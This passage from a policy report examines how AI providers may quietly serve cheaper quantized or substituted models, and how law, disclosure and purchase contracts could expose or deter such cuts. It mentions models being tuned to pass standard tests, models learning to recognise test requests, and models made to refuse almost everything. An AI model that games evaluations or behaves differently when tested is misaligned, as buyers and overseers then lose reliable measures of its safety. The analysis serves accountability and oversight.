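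When outside researchers get access to monitor a model after release, the Code entitles them to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards. This is sensible for finding the worst dangers, but the cheap version that most people use may be a different one.

The EU closes the gap that California leaves for distilled models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing power used to create the original model also counts for its quantized and distilled versions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But a host that quantizes another company's model is usually exempt. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's computing power. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations,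 that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and quantization uses a tiny fraction of that.

The high-risk rules are broader, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Once the rules apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the rules, after a "substantial modification."

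The definition of substantial modification in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* covers a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the purpose of the rule, is broader and includes any change that "may affect" compliance. A company that sells hiring software could therefore plan for a 4-bit version in its first assessment and switch to it later without a second assessment. If its supplier made the switch without telling the company, the change would be unplanned, but the company might not know about it. In June 2026 the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

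| Rule | Must the provider test a cheaper version again? | Whom must it tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Only if its own framework treats the version as substantially modified | The public, in that case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, unless the state office adds requirements | The public, in that case |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, if the change materially undermines its safety case | The AI Office, and sometimes the public |
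| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Yes, if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Authorities that ask for the records |

The first three rules mainly cover very large harms, so a cheaper version that gave worse medical advice or produced more stereotypes could fall outside all of them.

### Deceptive claims

Consumer law covers more ordinary harms. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, whether or not the seller meant to. EU law has a similar ban on misleading consumers.

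A reseller that advertises GPT-5 and delivers a small open model clearly makes a false claim. It is harder to say whether a provider deceives customers by serving a 4-bit version of the model it advertises, because a model's name doesn't specify a precision. The case for deception is stronger if the provider advertises the full-precision model's test scores, since customers could reasonably assume the scores apply to the version they are buying.

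The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer," had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A company can break this rule without knowing that its claim is false, so a provider that says its service refuses 99% of harmful requests needs evidence for the version it actually serves.

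The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. A provider can also avoid liability by making no safety claims. A provider that openly serves a less safe version deceives nobody, even if that version harms people who aren't its customers.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

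In August 2026, Ferrara proposed that safety evaluations record the precision and configuration of the version tested, and called this "a small, cheap, and specific ask." Ferrara also argued that evaluations should include long, open-ended answers in several languages, because companies will otherwise use the standard short tests, which the quantized models in *QuantiBias* passed.

A label such as "2-bit" is not enough to identify a version, because most versions keep more bits than their names suggest. Ferrara found that one model labeled 2-bit mixed nine number formats, with about 2.1 bits in some layers and 4.5 in the output layer. Two servers can also load identical weights but do the arithmetic at different precisions, so a disclosure has to cover both the weight formats and the arithmetic precision.

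A provider could answer most of a buyer's questions in one paragraph, such as this invented one:

> Since November 3, 2026, requests to Example-3 have gone to version 3.2. We store its weights at an average of 4.6 bits, compared with 16 bits for the version in our system card, and do the arithmetic at 8 bits. The default reasoning effort is medium. On October 28, we sent the same 6,000 harmful requests in six languages to both versions. The system card version complied with 3.1% and the served version with 3.4%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points (95% interval: −0.1 to 0.7). We ran both tests with our safety classifiers, which check every request. We have not tested the served version for stereotypes in long answers. At busy times, some requests go to Example-3 Mini, which complied with 5.2% on the same test. We label each response with the model that wrote it, and we list every change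 to this configuration in a public log.

With the earlier invented figures, a 0.4-point rise in harmful compliance is enough to outweigh a saving of $0.002 per request. The interval in this disclosure doesn't rule out a rise that large, so a careful buyer might ask for a larger test or pay for full precision. The sentence about stereotypes is also useful because it shows that a rule can make a provider admit it didn't run a test.

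### Whether disclosure works

Most users would never read that paragraph. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. If AI customers behave the same way, disclosure will barely raise π, the chance that they notice a cut. Even customers who notice may not leave if the harm falls on strangers.

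Laws that make companies reveal data breaches offer some evidence that disclosure can help, though the estimated benefit is modest. *Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2012) describes these laws as a response to the lack of reliable data on losses, and notes that more than 30 American states had passed one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

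Companies may also optimize for whatever test a rule requires. If the rule specifies a standard set of English prompts, a provider can train its quantized model on similar prompts and restore its score without fixing refusals in Korean or Arabic.

Security certification has a poor record here. Laboratories evaluate the security of products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, but Moore and Anderson write that such schemes "have been repeatedly gamed." Anderson had written in 2001 that this happens partly because the seller pays for the evaluation and chooses the laboratory, so it can look for the one that asks the fewest questions. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson used a paper clip to tap card details and PINs from a payment terminal that had supposedly passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

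Certificates may attract the worst sellers, who have the most to gain from looking trustworthy. Anderson and Moore cited research by Benjamin Edelman in which about 8% of websites certified by one large company were malicious, compared with about 3% of websites overall.

AI evaluations could develop the same problems. SB 53 requires large developers to report how much they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU Code generally requires outside evaluators who don't depend financially on the provider, but the provider still selects them.

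Disclosures can help customers who never read them, because a few specialists can check them on everyone's behalf. A hospital can employ someone to check the configuration of a medical assistant. Smaller customers benefit from that check if they get the same configuration, but not if the provider gives the hospital full precision and everyone else a cheaper version.

Insurers can charge more for an untested version, and courts can compare a company's records with what it told customers. Both actions raise λ, the share of harm the provider bears, so they can change the provider's decision even when customers don't care. But a general description of the configuration doesn't prove which version answered a particular person, so a court would need dated logs that link answers to versions. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, and the EU Code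 requires them to keep model documentation for at least ten, but neither rule clearly covers such logs.

### Trade secrets and small changes

Providers have good reasons to keep some details private. The exact threshold of a safety classifier could help an attacker, and a full account of a routing system could show competitors how to cut costs. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redaction. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full report, while any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. Providers have much less reason to keep average precision or the date of the last test private. In the audit of open-model hosts on OpenRouter described earlier, 27 of 37 endpoints already stated their precision.

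A new filing for every change would also take a lot of work. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk. A provider that changed its configuration 50 times a year and ran a full evaluation each time would need 1,000 business days of testing per risk, or about four years' work for one team. Delays can also do harm. A long wait for approval would have held back the October 2025 update that made ChatGPT's fast model much safer for people in distress.

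A better rule would match the amount of testing to the change. The provider would log every change and run a short comparison of refusals after any cut in precision, model size, reasoning or safety checks. It would repeat the full assessment only if the comparison showed a material loss or was too small to rule one out. Each comparison should be with the last fully assessed version, not the previous version. Otherwise, five successive cuts that each raise harmful compliance by a negligible 0.3 points could add up to a 1.5-point rise without triggering a full assessment.

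## Purchase contracts that specify the model or pay for measured results

Even without a law, a buyer with enough bargaining power can require in its contract that the provider test cheaper versions of the model, or it can pay only for answers that pass a check. A contract requirement stops only the cost-cutting changes it covers, but paying for results discourages any change that makes fewer answers pass. Paying for results can, however, cost far more than the model itself.

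### The American government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from. Its new AI clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, where providers would normally reserve the right to change their models.

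*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describe the contract terms that matter most for a cheaper version of a model.

| Subject | What the government gets | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing a model | Access to the old and new models together for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The contractor need only make reasonable efforts |
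| Changes that weaken safety or accuracy, or increase bias | Notice within seven days, including the negative effects found | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| Testing | The right to run its own automated tests on the system its staff use | The contractor need only make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Routing | A summary of which models handled a request | Only if the system records this |
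| Remedies | The right to suspend use at any time, and decommissioning costs after termination for cause | The costs are capped at 25% of the order |

A contractor that never tests its cheaper version has nothing to report under the notice rule, but agencies can run their own tests. An agency could send 6,000 harmful requests when it signs the contract, keep the answers, and repeat the test every week. At 1,000 tokens per answer and Opus's list price, each run would cost $150, or about $7,800 a year, plus the cost of judging the answers.

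The first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also let the government keep its test questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a provider to train a cheap version of the model to pass the tests.

Many contractors build on another company's model and can't control when that company retires it. These contractors only have to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor model.

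The March draft mentioned neither precision nor reasoning effort. It required 30 days' notice before a contractor brought in a new AI supplier, but did not clearly require advance notice when an existing supplier switched to a cheaper version. It also provided no refund for the period when the government paid full price for a weakened model.

Other public purchasing rules are less specific about cheaper versions. M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, directs agencies to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features or components, and a quantized copy of the same model arguably adds neither. The EU has voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI. They follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and accuracy, and let the buyer audit the supplier. The March 2025 version leaves payment and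 liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that wants a refund has to add that term.

### Terms for particular hidden cuts

Because a pinned version fixes only the weights, a contract has to deal with the other ways to save separately.

| Hidden cut | Useful term | How the buyer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower precision | A minimum number of bits, or no material rise in harmful compliance | Attestation by secure hardware, or repeated safety tests |
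| Smaller replacement model | A pinned version, with notice and a period of access to both | The buyer's own tests on both models |
| Routing to a cheaper model | A list of permitted models | A record of which model answered each request |
| Less reasoning | A fixed effort setting instead of the provider's default | Reasoning tokens used, and accuracy on hard questions |
| Fallback at busy times | An approved fallback, or a delay instead of a switch | Tests at busy hours |
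| Lighter safety checks | A maximum share of dangerous test requests missed | Tests on the live service |

Vendors eventually retire even pinned versions. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 14 months after the date in that version's name. The 61 days' notice helps only if the customer can test the successor and fix any problems in that time. Zava points out that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tool on the same day, and advises buyers to keep control of their test cases and scoring methods.

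A refund has to exceed the provider's saving because the buyer won't discover every cut. Suppose that a request costs the buyer $0.02, a hidden cut saves the provider $0.002, and the buyer has a one in five chance of discovering it. If the provider only has to return the saving, it expects to pay back $0.0004 per request and keeps the other $0.0016. To deter the cut, the refund must be at least

$0.002 ÷ 0.2 = $0.01

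for each affected request, or half the price. The buyer also needs dated records of the configuration to know which requests the cut affected.

### Paying for answers that pass a check

A contract can also leave the choice of model to the provider and pay according to the quality of the answers. Suppose a cheap model costs the provider $0.01 per answer and passes the buyer's check 70% of the time, while a strong model costs $0.04 and passes 90% of the time. The buyer can't see which one answered. With a flat fee, the provider earns $0.03 more by using the cheap model. If the buyer instead pays a bonus b for each answer that passes, the provider has no reason to substitute the cheap model when

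b × (0.90 − 0.70) ≥ $0.04 − $0.01.

The bonus must therefore be at least $0.15. The strong model passes 90% of the time, so the buyer pays $0.135 per answer on average, more than three times what the model costs to run. The buyer pays the additional $0.095 because it cannot observe which model is used.

The buyer could avoid this extra cost if the provider agreed to pay for failures.

| Contract | Payment if the answer passes | Payment if it fails | Provider's profit, strong model | Provider's profit, cheap model | Average cost to buyer with the strong model |
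| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat fee | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0 | $0.03 | $0.04 |
| Bonus only | $0.15 | $0 | $0.095 | $0.095 | $0.135 |
| Bonus and penalty | $0.055 | −$0.095 | $0 | $0 | $0.04 |

In the last two rows the provider earns the same from either model, so a real contract would pay slightly more to make the provider prefer the one the buyer wants. When modeling such contracts, economists usually rule out the last row by assuming that the provider never pays the buyer.

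If buyers can only offer a bonus, some will settle for the cheap model even though the strong one is worth its cost. A buyer who could see which model was used should choose the strong one whenever a good answer was worth more than $0.15. With the bonus, the strong model costs the buyer $0.125 more than the cheap one priced at cost, so a good answer has to be worth more than $0.625. A check that better distinguished the two models would make the bonus much smaller. If the cheap model passed only 40% of the time, the bonus would fall to $0.06 and the average payment to $0.054.

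Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen applied this kind of contract to language models in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024). The buyer in the example knows what each model costs to run, but real buyers usually don't, so the three researchers looked for contracts that work across a range of possible costs. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes two types they designed: threshold contracts, which pay only above a set quality, and monotone contracts, in which the payment never falls as quality rises.

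### When checking is expensive

A reliable check of an answer's quality can cost more than the answer itself. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two-stage contracts. The buyer first looks at a cheap but unreliable sign of quality, such as the answer's length, then either pays the provider straight away or buys a better check first. The contract sets the payments and specifies which first results lead to the second check.

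The cost of checking can cancel out the benefit of a better model. In one of the paper's examples, the strong model costs $1 and produces an answer worth $2, while the cheap one costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The first check reveals nothing, and the second costs the buyer $1. The buyer also pays the provider $1, which leaves no gain.

Saig and colleagues proved that finding the best two-stage contract, or even a reasonable approximation, is computationally intractable in general. The problem is tractable if the provider has only a few models to choose from or if the two checks are independent. With independent checks, the best contract for getting the provider to use the most expensive model pays for only one combination of results.

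The researchers calculated a contract from benchmark data for 805 questions and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. It pays $0.03 for an answer longer than 250 characters without checking it further. Shorter answers get a second check, and the contract pays $0.47 for those judged better than a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. These payments make GPT-4o the provider's best choice. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt its checks to earlier results.

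That gain depends on the assumption that an answer better than the reference is worth $2. The provider in this calculation also chooses only among three models, while a real provider could tell its model to write shorter or longer answers to earn more.

In a second experiment, on 500 software bugs, the contract could require two tests of each model's work and then eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract required the additional eight if the model had passed both of the first two. When tests cost more, it required the additional eight if the model had failed both, and at a still higher cost it never required them.

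A buyer can save money by checking answers at random and paying more for each one that passes. In the earlier example, the buyer could check one answer in ten and pay $1.50 for each checked answer that passes. The provider would expect the same income, and the buyer would save 90% of the cost of checking. Checking one answer in a thousand and paying $150, or one in a million and paying $150,000, would save even more. Saig and colleagues proved that there is no optimal contract of this kind when checking is costly and necessary, because the buyer can always gain by checking less and promising more. A provider would be unlikely to accept a contract that almost never pays, so the researchers also studied contracts with more realistic limits. One such limit is that a closer inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a code review finds a security hole.

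### When the provider also decides how long the model reasons

A provider can save by making a strong model reason less, as well as by replacing it. Sreenivas and Larson included both choices. In their contract, the provider gets a share α of the value of its answers and pays for the computing. They model accuracy as

q = M·(1 − e^(−k·x)),

where x is the number of reasoning tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly additional tokens help. If each token costs c, measured relative to the value of a point of accuracy, the provider earns most by using

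x = (1/k)·ln(α·M·k/c)

tokens. A smaller share therefore buys less reasoning. Below a certain share, it also makes the cheap model more profitable than the strong one.

The table applies these formulas to the paper's measurements of two Llama models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The larger model costs four times as much per token. The token counts include the start-up tokens each model uses before its accuracy rises above zero.

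| Provider's share | Model it chooses | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Value left for the buyer (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | Llama 1B | 510 | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | Llama 1B | 690 | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Llama 3B | 590 | 71% | 44 |
| 50% | Llama 3B | 660 | 74% | 37 |
| 100% | Llama 3B | 800 | 78% | 0 |

The buyer does best by offering 37%, just enough to make the provider switch to the larger model. If it offers one percentage point less, it loses 24 points of accuracy. Even at 37%, the provider uses fewer tokens than would be best for the two together, because it pays for every token but receives only part of the benefit.

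Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning algorithm act as the provider for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, without access to the formulas. For these two models, the algorithm switched at a share of about 41%, against a predicted 37%. On MATH, the predictions for other pairs were typically within 10% to 15% of the results. When the more expensive model was never worth its cost to the provider, the algorithm learned to always choose the cheaper one.

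These results show that a simple program can find the most profitable choice, but not that real prices would lead providers to the stronger model. Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves, and for most pairs they chose costs that would produce a switch. They also assumed that checking is free and that the buyer knows the provider's costs. Unlike math problems, much of the work that businesses give to AI has no known answers.

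Paying for accuracy can also make safety worse. The economists Holmström and Milgrom explained in 1991 that a worker who earns a bonus for one measurable task will neglect others. Kadadekar's quantized Llama model had a higher quality score than the original but refused far fewer harmful requests, so a contract that paid for quality scores would have paid more for the quantized model.

### Why a bonus fails for rare harms

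A buyer could try to solve this by paying for safety too, but a bonus becomes absurdly expensive when failures are rare. Suppose again that the strong model costs $0.03 more, and that it causes a serious failure in 1 of 10,000 requests, compared with 2 in 10,000 for the cheap model. A bonus for each request without a failure deters substitution when

b × 0.0001 ≥ $0.03,

so b must be at least $300. The buyer would have to pay this on practically every request. For a million requests, it would pay about $300 million for a service that costs $40,000 to run, which no buyer would do.

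A penalty of $300 for each failure gives the provider the same incentive.

| Per million requests | Strong model | Cheap model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running the model | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected failures | 100 | 200 |
| Expected penalties | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Provider's total cost | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The provider would need a $70,000 fee to break even. The buyer would get $30,000 of this back in penalties, so its net payment would be only the cost of the strong model.

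The hypothetical cut used throughout saves $0.002 per request and adds one $50,000 harm per 10 million requests. By the same calculation, the penalty would have to be $20,000 per harm to offset the saving. That is 40% of the damage, the same threshold as for λ, the provider's share of harm, so a contract with penalties works as a private form of liability.

Like liability, a contractual penalty works only if someone can detect the failure and the provider can pay. If only one failure in ten is detected, the $300 penalty has to be $3,000. When a model helps a fraudster, the buyer may never find out. American courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than any reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss. This is a particular problem when the harm is to strangers, because it may cost the buyer nothing.

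A buyer can avoid waiting for actual harm by penalizing failures on test requests. Suppose the provider answers 10 million requests a month for this buyer, so the cut saves it $20,000. The buyer mixes in 6,000 harmful test requests. If the cut raises the harmful-compliance rate by one percentage point, the provider should fail about 60 more of them. A charge of

$20,000 ÷ 60 = $333

for each additional failure cancels the saving. The contract could set a baseline from the approved version, charge the provider for each failure above it and credit the provider for each one below. A provider that made no cut would then break even on average.

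Test requests let the buyer measure every month a harm that would otherwise be too rare to measure. But the provider may learn to recognize these requests, or make the model refuse almost everything. The buyer would need to keep changing the tests and include harmless requests that the model should answer.

### Which buyers can demand such terms, and who else benefits

Saig and colleagues expect organizations with market power, such as a large healthcare company, to negotiate payment for results, and say a provider might offer such terms voluntarily to attract customers. A small firm that accepts standard terms online is unlikely to get a custom penalty or a fixed precision, but it can still choose a provider that offers pinned versions and run its own tests.

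Even the American government had to compromise on its AI contract clause. GSA published the second draft in June and invited comments until August 3 (Federal Register, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), industry had pushed back strongly against the first draft. The second capped contractors' liability for decommissioning costs and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected.

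The final clause weakened some terms that would help expose a hidden cut. In March, GSA wanted contractors to explain why their systems had routed a request to a particular model, and to supply tools for testing the live service. Under the final version, contractors must provide routing records only where the system keeps them, and need only make their best efforts to supply the tools. But the government kept its right to run tests and gained a broader right to suspend a model.

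A powerful buyer may also want less protection for people outside the contract. The March draft barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies." It also stated that nobody had to retrain the model, so the term would probably have affected safety classifiers more than trained refusals. Such a term might prevent a model from refusing legitimate government work, but it could also remove checks that protect people outside the contract.

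Other customers benefit from the government's tests, as they do from a hospital's checks, only if the provider serves them the same configuration. GSA's clause could make this more common, because companies that build products for the government may ask their model suppliers for similar terms and use the same model for private customers. But the clause gives the public no right to object if a provider serves everyone else a cheaper version.
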